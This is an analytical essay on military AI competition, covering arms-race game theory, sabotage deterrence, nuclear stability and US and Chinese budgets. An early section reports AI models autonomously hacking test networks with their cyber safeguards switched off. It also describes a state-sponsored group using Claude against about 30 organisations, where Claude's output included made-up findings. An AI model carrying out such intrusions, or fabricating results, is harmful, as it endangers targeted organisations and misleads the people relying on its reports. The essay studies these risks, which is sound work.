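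| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, tested hypotheses and built their own tools. A model with a 78% chance of success would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably higher than 78%. But because every run attacked the same network, the results are much weaker evidence about other networks.

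The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real company's staff might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity and disconnect the affected machines. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' new behaviour suggested further abilities. The models may be more skilled than the test showed, but that is not a reason to expect the same success rate against a defended network.

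A second test, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware and had more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved an "elite" one.

Progress has still been very fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the AI Security Institute's earlier, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Industrial control systems operate physical equipment such as pumps and valves, so this result, though also only from a simulation, bears more directly on power and water supplies than Zero Energy does.

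### Repairs, attacks and state use

Defenders use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. A fix protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each network separately.

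Installing fixes takes time, however, and many organisations are slow. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if a program crashes the target's server, but a hospital that lets a program change its live systems could lose access to patient records.

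By November 2026 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, and the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Geo News lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets, but does not attribute those attacks to any state.

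The best-documented case of state use is one that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and Claude did most of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output also included made-up findings, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers were spying and did not shut anything down. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, which is better evidence of AI use than a guess based on the style of an attack, but it published too little for outsiders to check who was responsible.

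Malicious software can spread well beyond its first target without AI. In 2018, WannaCry stopped chip production at Taiwan's TSMC for several days after a supplier brought in an infected tool (Sablak, 2025, *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead to*). An AI model that could adapt to each new network might spread further, but no public case shows one causing a chain of failures across power, communications and finance. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

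## Theory: why states might race, and when racing is dangerous

When a government fields a weapon or a hacking program too early, some of the harm usually falls on civilians, neighbouring countries and shared networks. The government may also believe that waiting will help a rival. Theorists study this choice with small mathematical models, which show how states that would all prefer restraint can still end up racing.

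### Two states and one choice

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a new autonomous weapon that needs two more years of testing. Each can wait for the results or deploy the weapon early. The table lists the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B restrains itself | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and get 2, when they could both have had 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even between states that don't want to attack each other.

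The payoff for deploying early while the other state restrains itself might be 2.5 rather than 4 if untested weapons often break down or allies would object. A state that expects the other to restrain itself then does best to do the same, since 3 is more than 2.5, but a state that expects the other to deploy early still does best to deploy. Joint restraint is now stable if each state trusts the other, but joint deployment is stable too. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and deployment is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so A should restrain itself only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that both want restraint will both deploy if each is only 60% sure that the other will restrain itself.

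*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares situations of this second kind to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each may run after a rabbit if he doubts the others. Jervis also found officials ranking outcomes in much the same way. In 1903 a British army memo on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did. Its author favoured building and never mentioned the possibility of neither country building.

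Verification helps in both games, but in different ways. In the stag hunt, each state will hold back if it is confident that its rival will too, and inspectors can provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by deploying even when it is certain of its rival's restraint, so inspectors must catch cheating early enough for the rival to respond. If they catch it with probability *d*, and the rival then deploys too, cheating yields 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint when *d* is above one half.

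Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the chips had been used. To protect the scheme, inspectors would closely examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices. Someone who slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production would have a 63% chance of being caught at this stage, but only about a 10% chance with 100 devices. They also warn that stealing a powerful model from the protected system might take just one compromised device. Sampling is therefore better at catching a large secret training project than a small theft.

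Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the United States and Europe should build AI-guided forces much faster, and calls reliable verification "nearly impossible" because states can hide or falsify software and training data. If inspectors would miss most cheating, early deployment is the rational choice in the first game. But the detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheat would gain. If deploying alone were worth 3.5 instead of 4, a one-in-three chance of detection would remove the gain. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones so that a single betrayal gains little.

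### The security dilemma and software

The payoffs depend partly on the weapons. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is strongest when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. To judge whether attack has the advantage, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its enemy spends on attacking forces. He also asks whether a state with a given force does better to strike first or to wait.

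| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and gain by striking first | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly secure |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression can succeed, but preparations give a warning | Most stable |

Leaders act on what they believe about these conditions, and they can be wrong. Before 1914 European governments thought attack had a large advantage, so each felt pressure to move before its enemies did. Trenches and machine guns then gave the advantage to defence. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

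Whether software helps attack or defence depends on how it is used. Ferguson describes a strip about 20 miles wide along the Ukrainian front where drones kill most things that move, which helps whichever army is defending. Similar guidance in a long-range drone helps an army attack fuel depots far behind the front. In computer security, a program that finds flaws can help attackers or defenders. Earlier wars also give reason to be cautious about any general verdict. Analysts first concluded from the 1973 Arab–Israeli war that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but Jervis reports that later studies cast doubt on this.

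Offensive and defensive software are even harder to tell apart than offensive and defensive weapons, which diplomats argued over between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Military experts at one conference proposed mobility as a partial test, since an army cannot invade with a gun fixed in a fort. Software has no comparable property. Code that matches camera images to a map can guide an interceptor or a bomber, and an update can change the list of targets overnight. Inspectors would learn more from a drone's range, its warhead and the number stockpiled than from its code.

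*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. Rivals may also misread each other's motives. As *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* puts it, what one side considers reasonable hedging "appears to others as aggression".

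AI weapons therefore mostly belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where rivals can infer little about a state's intentions from its build-up. Even so, reassurance is not the right policy towards every rival. Jervis warns that leaders alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened state, as British governments did with Hitler. Advocates of faster development can fairly cite that case.

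### Richardson's equations

When defence has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's new weapons with a smaller increase of its own, so the build-up slows and stops. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had described this kind of process with a pair of equations, in which *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

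The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one state's arms grow. Here *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, *a* measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances or ambitions that would make it arm anyway. If *k* is smaller than *a*, both states settle at the level *g*/(*a* − *k*).

If *a* = *g* = 1 for both states, each state's arms settle at 2 when *k* = 0.5 and at 10 when *k* = 0.9, but grow without limit when *k* = 1.1. Small changes in *k* have large effects near the threshold, since raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level to 20.

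A stable build-up and a runaway one look much the same in their early years. If both states start from zero and time is in years, each has 0.95 units of arms after one year when *k* is 0.9, and 1.05 when *k* is 1.1. After ten years the figures are 6.3 and 17.2. A few years of spending data may therefore not be enough to tell which kind of build-up is under way. Rising budgets in both states also do not prove that either is racing. When *k* = 0, neither state reacts to the other, but both still build up from 0 towards 1 because of *g*.

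Jervis says that Richardson's theory fits the years before the First World War well. But the theory leaves out bargaining and foresight, and it treats arms as a single quantity. One software update can improve thousands of drones at little cost, so a measure based on spending would miss much of what AI adds.

### Races to be first

Some competitions are about finishing first instead of having more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*,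 where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

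*es*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five teams at full enmity, the risk rises to 80%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also show how knowledge changes the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Spread of capability and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
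|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a strong team takes risks if it can see that its rival is close behind. Openness therefore helps in the second row, where enmity is moderate, but does harm in the third.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, although real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but make the result uncertain. If one state's score is ahead by *L*, its chance of winning is

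1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. In a decisive race, a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of victory, so the risk of disaster is usually higher.

Whether openness is dangerous also depends on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Sharing information would therefore be safer while a technology is young and nobody knows what will work, but it could make rivals rush when they are close to succeeding. The danger is greater if the loser runs risky tests as well as the winner, because each state's own caution then protects it less.

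Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed that the contest was close, and the United States sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the fit does not test it. Some of their labels are also debatable. They describe South Africa's secret nuclear programme as only a small gap behind a capable leader, though it ended with six bombs while the superpowers had thousands.

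Two assumptions in both models fit AI weapons poorly. The first is that a disaster hurts every state equally, which is reasonable for an escaped pathogen or an AI beyond anyone's control. A Patriot battery that shoots down a friendly jet harms its own side, so its owner has a strong reason to test it. A drone that mistakes a bus for a truck may harm only the enemy's civilians, so its owner has less reason to test it than a state in the models would. The second assumption is that safety always reduces performance. Waiting for a person's approval slows a weapon down, but testing that removes false positives makes it both safer and more effective.

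Later work considers what a state does when it is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a wide gap makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high. A state that fears domination by a bitter enemy has less to lose by gambling. *The IAEA Solution* explores a possible solution in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

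### The case for going first

Advocates of racing argue that AI forces deter attack, that an early lead could last, and that rivals will not hold back. In support of deterrence, Ferguson argues that only defences that use AI could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-guided drones, because people react too slowly. The speed of jet-powered drones over Ukraine supports this. But this is an argument for having good defences in time, which a state can do without being first to field every weapon.

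A more ambitious argument for racing is that the winner would gain a lasting lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing assume that a state could build AGI soon, that the first to control it could dominate all others, and that some rival is already trying to build it or soon will. On those assumptions, each state faces a prisoner's dilemma and ought to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that conclusion, partly because they doubt the winner could dominate.

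Imitation is one reason to doubt that a lead would last. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that battle-tested AI is already spreading between states, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. Followers can also copy what worked and skip the leader's failures. Ferguson's best reply is that factories, combat data and the ability to reorganise an army are much harder to steal than a design. A short lead could also be enough for a state willing to use it at once.

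Haste also causes accidents. Kempkey and colleagues warn that leaders who expect a decisive advantage may deploy AI early in ways that are hard to reverse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on the size of the risk, but also on their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Ministers have advisers and far more at stake than volunteers, so the experiment is better evidence that the fear exists than of how strongly it affects governments. Advocates of racing reply, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, that researchers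 need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, so slowing AI down would also slow that work.

The most serious objection to racing is that it could provoke a pre-emptive attack. If a lead in AI would let one state dominate the rest, the others have a reason to attack before it gets that lead. A larger expected advantage strengthens both the case for racing and a rival's reason to attack, so advocates of racing need to explain why a rival would not attack first. If a lead would bring only a modest advantage, rivals have less reason to attack, but there is also less reason to hurry.

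States may still race because they distrust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think a state can influence what its opponent does. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That judgement does not cover weapons such as drones. It could also become outdated if Beijing changed its policy, which no outsider could rule out.

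### The threat to nuclear retaliation

A state that could still destroy its attacker after absorbing a nuclear strike has little reason to fear an attack or to strike first. Jervis argues that this second-strike capability has much the same effect as a strong defence, although no defence can stop the missiles. Submarines provide it best, and since their missiles are not the main weapon against other submarines, each side can add submarines without endangering the other's.

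Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. An attacker would need an extraordinarily high success rate to destroy every launcher. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker destroys each with 95% probability, about five survive on average. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%, assuming each strike succeeds or fails independently. This supports an argument that Rendall and colleagues attribute to the political scientist James Fearon, that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. A defender can move launchers more often, build decoys and jam sensors.

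That calculation is weakest in its assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A new way of detecting submarines might expose the whole fleet at once, and the owner might not know, but nobody can calculate the chance of such a discovery from a model.

Fear alone could do harm, because a government that believes its forces are exposed may put them on higher alert or let a computer order the launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Several nuclear powers have given assurances about human control, but Rendall and colleagues think automation might still appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Jervis argues that the 1950s, when bombers and missiles were vulnerable on the ground, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable they were. An exaggerated claim that AI can track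 every submarine could therefore make a crisis worse.

States can also gain when their rivals' forces are better protected. Around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened sites. By the same logic, a navy could decide not to develop AI for hunting missile submarines. But Jervis notes that navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping, and study detection to keep their own submarines hidden.

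### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its model training and, if those failed, attack the data centres. A state that expected this would have no reason to try for dominance. In the two-state game, the threat lowers the payoff of 4, and it requires neither trust nor a treaty.

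Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be part of an alternative to racing, alongside cooperation. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which responds to an obvious attack, sabotage must come before a danger appears, and saboteurs must judge a rival's secret research from outside. Because real bids for dominance may be rare, most alarms could be false. If 5% of suspicious projects were real bids, and intelligence agencies flagged 90% of those and 10% of the others, only about a third of the flagged projects would be real. Most sabotage would then hit ordinary research, and each attack could start the war that sabotage was meant to prevent.

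Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. The drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that a data centre is easy to damage, but a state that stores copies of its model elsewhere would lose time and computing power but keep the model. The threat is even less useful against weapons already in service, because an army may have copied the software onto thousands of drones. Supporters can answer that a delay is valuable if it gives governments time to negotiate, and that rivals could agree on which projects would trigger a response. However, the rivals would need inspections to apply such an agreement, and the plan was supposed to work without verification.

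### What models can establish without data

A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and it can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. The prisoner's dilemma shows that a race can start without an aggressor, and Armstrong and colleagues show that more information does not always make a race safer. But no model can give the probability that the United States and China will race, because nobody has measured their *k*, *e* or *m*. The algebra also cannot show whether the payoff from deploying alone is closer to 4 or to 2.5.

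The historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed, according to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Richardson and some later researchers found that rapid build-ups and wars tend to go together. Horn found in 1987 that brief periods of rapid arming did not raise the risk of war. Sample found in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher risk of conflict, but not those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because states also arm when they already expect a war.

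The atomic bomb project shows that a model can explain the start of a race better than its end. American scientists took risks partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

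## Budgets, purchases and official statements: is there an arms race?

Nobody has measured how strongly the United States and China react to each other's weapons, but their budgets, contracts and official speeches provide some evidence. If they are in an arms race, spending on the weapons should be growing unusually fast, and officials should name the rival they are arming against and respond to what it does.

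Britain's naval race with Germany before the First World War passes all three tests. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two battleships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. Modern cases are rarely so clear. A minister may name a rival to help win funding, and spending can jump because a technology has become cheap or has worked in somebody else's war, so the third test matters most.

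### The American budget request

The Trump administration asked Congress for $1,450 billion for the Pentagon, which it calls the Department of War. The request is for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and is 44% higher than the year before. Of the total, $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The table uses figures from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

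| | Request | Share of total | Part that needs reconciliation | Remainder as a share of the regular $1,100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 4.0% | At least $46.0 billion | 1.1% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | 3.7% | $39.2 billion | 1.3% |
| Defences against drones | $20.6 billion | 1.4% | $14.4 billion | 0.6% |

On paper, the new request passes the growth test. The Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), and the new request was about four times that.

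Most press coverage concentrated on one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) noted that the drone money alone would rank among the world's ten largest defence budgets. But the Pentagon created DAWG only in 2025 and had been buying drones through other offices for decades, so total drone spending would grow far less than DAWG's 240-fold increase.

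Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money. All but $1 billion of DAWG's request depends on reconciliation, which *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) called a gamble in April. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for it (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

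The bill outlined in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion for DAWG to the regular budget. If the $1 billion already in the request is kept, DAWG would get $4 billion, which is about 7% of what it asked for but about 18 times its 2026 budget.

Without the reconciliation bill, the request for autonomous systems comes to about $15 billion, or 1.3% of the regular budget. The Pentagon's 2026 request for these systems was also about 1.3% of that year's total. The Senate's extra $3 billion would raise the share to about 1.6%. Whether American spending passes the growth test therefore depends largely on the reconciliation bill, which leaders in both parties do not expect to pass.

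Even approved money takes time to become weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee describes its bill as the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but the budget is 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

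### Strategy, Replicator and Maven

American officials openly name their rivals. The Senate committee lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Pentagon's budget book has a section on deterring China. In the same book, the Pentagon requests $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and data centres, which it says it needs "to win the AI arms race". This is good evidence of how officials want Congress to see the competition, but they have an obvious reason to describe it that way when asking for money.

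Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is a memorandum titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). It orders the armed forces to become "AI-first", with seven "pace-setting projects", wider access to military data and more computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One project, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to manage battles. The memorandum treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the memorandum's demand that the military build on its "lead over our adversaries". Theorists of racing worry about this reasoning because it makes a rival's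 progress a reason to accept less safety.

The Replicator programme shows how far deliveries of weapons can fall short of an announced plan. The Biden administration announced it in August 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and promised thousands of cheap drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline the Pentagon had delivered hundreds, according to officials cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). A former director of the programme said that thousands more were on contract and still being built. Several of the chosen drones had repeatedly failed in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by DroneXL (2025).

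Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides", but the Congressional Research Service found that only hundreds of drones had arrived, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Replicator's supporters say its more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. That could be true, and the Pentagon could support the claim by publishing the time from contract to delivery before and after the programme. Instead, it moved the whole portfolio to DAWG, under Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times later confirmed.

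Replicator partly passes the third test, since the Pentagon was responding to a particular rival's build-up, but that build-up was of Chinese ships and missiles rather than AI. This is better evidence of a general military competition in which AI is one tool than of a separate race in AI weapons.

Maven, a permanent programme since March 2026, is in much wider everyday use. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. The 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data between units.

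### Scharre's argument that states compete to adopt AI

Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, has long objected to the phrase "AI arms race". He argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no such race, but that military competition in AI was still dangerous. The paper notes that even Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official calling for more AI spending, had said in 2018 that "we're not yet in it".

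Scharre explained the argument more fully in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Scholars define an arms race as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg had searched the Pentagon's budget a few years earlier and found that about 1% went to AI. "That's not even a priority," Scharre said, adding that the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

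Scharre thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" instead. If the two countries' leading laboratories are six to twelve months apart, but the US military is five to ten years behind the laboratories, the gap between laboratories matters much less than how quickly each military learns to use existing AI. According to Annett and Giordano, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has said that the department deployed too little AI in the past. CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that people who talk of an arms race overlook the many steps between acquiring software and gaining military power.

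The 2027 request is the first strong evidence against Bloomberg's 1% figure, since it would give AI 4.0% of the total. But most of that is for the AI Arsenal, which the budget book calls a multi-year investment, so counting it all in one year overstates annual spending. The other $12.5 billion is just under 1% of the request. The Senate committee's bill would give the F-35 about $14 billion, so Scharre's comparison also still holds unless Congress pays for the Arsenal.

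The share of the budget is a weaker measure than it looks, however, because software can be cheap and still change how an army fights. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, about 0.02% of the department's annual budget, yet its model Claude was part of the system that helped choose targets in Iran. Bloomberg's 1% figure also came from a search for AI, so it may miss many drones with some onboard AI that are funded under other budget lines. Adding all autonomous and remotely operated systems would raise the regular 2027 share to about 2.5%, but that figure includes airframes, engines and drones that people steer by hand.

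A contest to adopt AI can still be an arms race. If the US Army speeds up its use of AI because the Chinese army has done so, and China then does the same in response, the two are racing to adopt it. Ferguson uses the term "arms race" but gives factories and the ability to reorganise an army much the same weight as Scharre does, so much of their disagreement is about the name. The remaining question is whether each side is reacting to the other, and the Chinese evidence on that is harder to interpret.

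### Chinese contracts, doctrine and parades

China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025, but the government doesn't publish how much it spends on military AI. Researchers have therefore studied the notices that Chinese military units post when they buy equipment.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 AI contracts. It estimated that the military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9% of China's official defence budget, close to what Bloomberg found for the Pentagon. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, many of them to private companies and universities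 outside the traditional arms industry. The two totals come from different searches, so they can't be used to measure growth.

Such notices are better evidence than speeches because a unit has to describe what it wants and sometimes what it will pay. But they leave out secret purchases and do not show that a product works or even exists. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) describes a Chinese tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. It also reports Chinese university researchers' claim that a system using the DeepSeek language model assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. As with the DASH experiments, speed alone does not show that the plans would work.

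Chinese doctrine is more open about where war is heading. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says that war is moving towards "intelligent" forms and accuses the United States of provoking competition between major powers. China therefore passes the second test too. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that Chinese strategists closely followed American plans for military AI and feared that the United States would open a new technological gap. This is some of the best public evidence that one side was reacting to the other, though it covers what strategists wrote, and generals' orders remain secret.

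China's military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included jet drones built to accompany crewed fighters, large submarine drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and four-legged robot "wolves". Officials said that everything on display was in active service. That may be true even of a weapon that only one unit has received for trials. To use it in a war, the military also has to manufacture it in quantity, train operators and mechanics, stock spare parts, protect its radio links and work out what to do when it fails. Many of the drones were carried on trucks, so spectators did not see them fly or choose targets.

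Official displays can greatly overstate how well a weapon works. Russia showed the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, at its Victory Day parade in May 2018. A few weeks later, a Russian military researcher reported that operators had lost contact with it during a trial in Syria, 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that Chinese specialists had similar worries, and often wrote about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust.

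A parade is weaker evidence that a weapon has been fielded than satellite pictures of drones at working airbases, repeated orders for spare parts or exercises by ordinary units would be. Outsiders also struggle to tell what the United States has fielded, because Replicator's numbers are secret. Analysts in each country can easily compare the other's best prototype with their own army's slow deliveries and conclude that their country is falling behind.

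### Russia, Ukraine and other states

Russia and Ukraine clearly pass all three tests. Each has revised its guidance, jammers and interceptors in response to the other's, often within weeks. They have also copied each other's organisation. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Russia's defence minister announced plans for one that December, and Russia confirmed in November 2025 that it had created the branch. But the two countries are at war, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how fast rivals at peace will arm.

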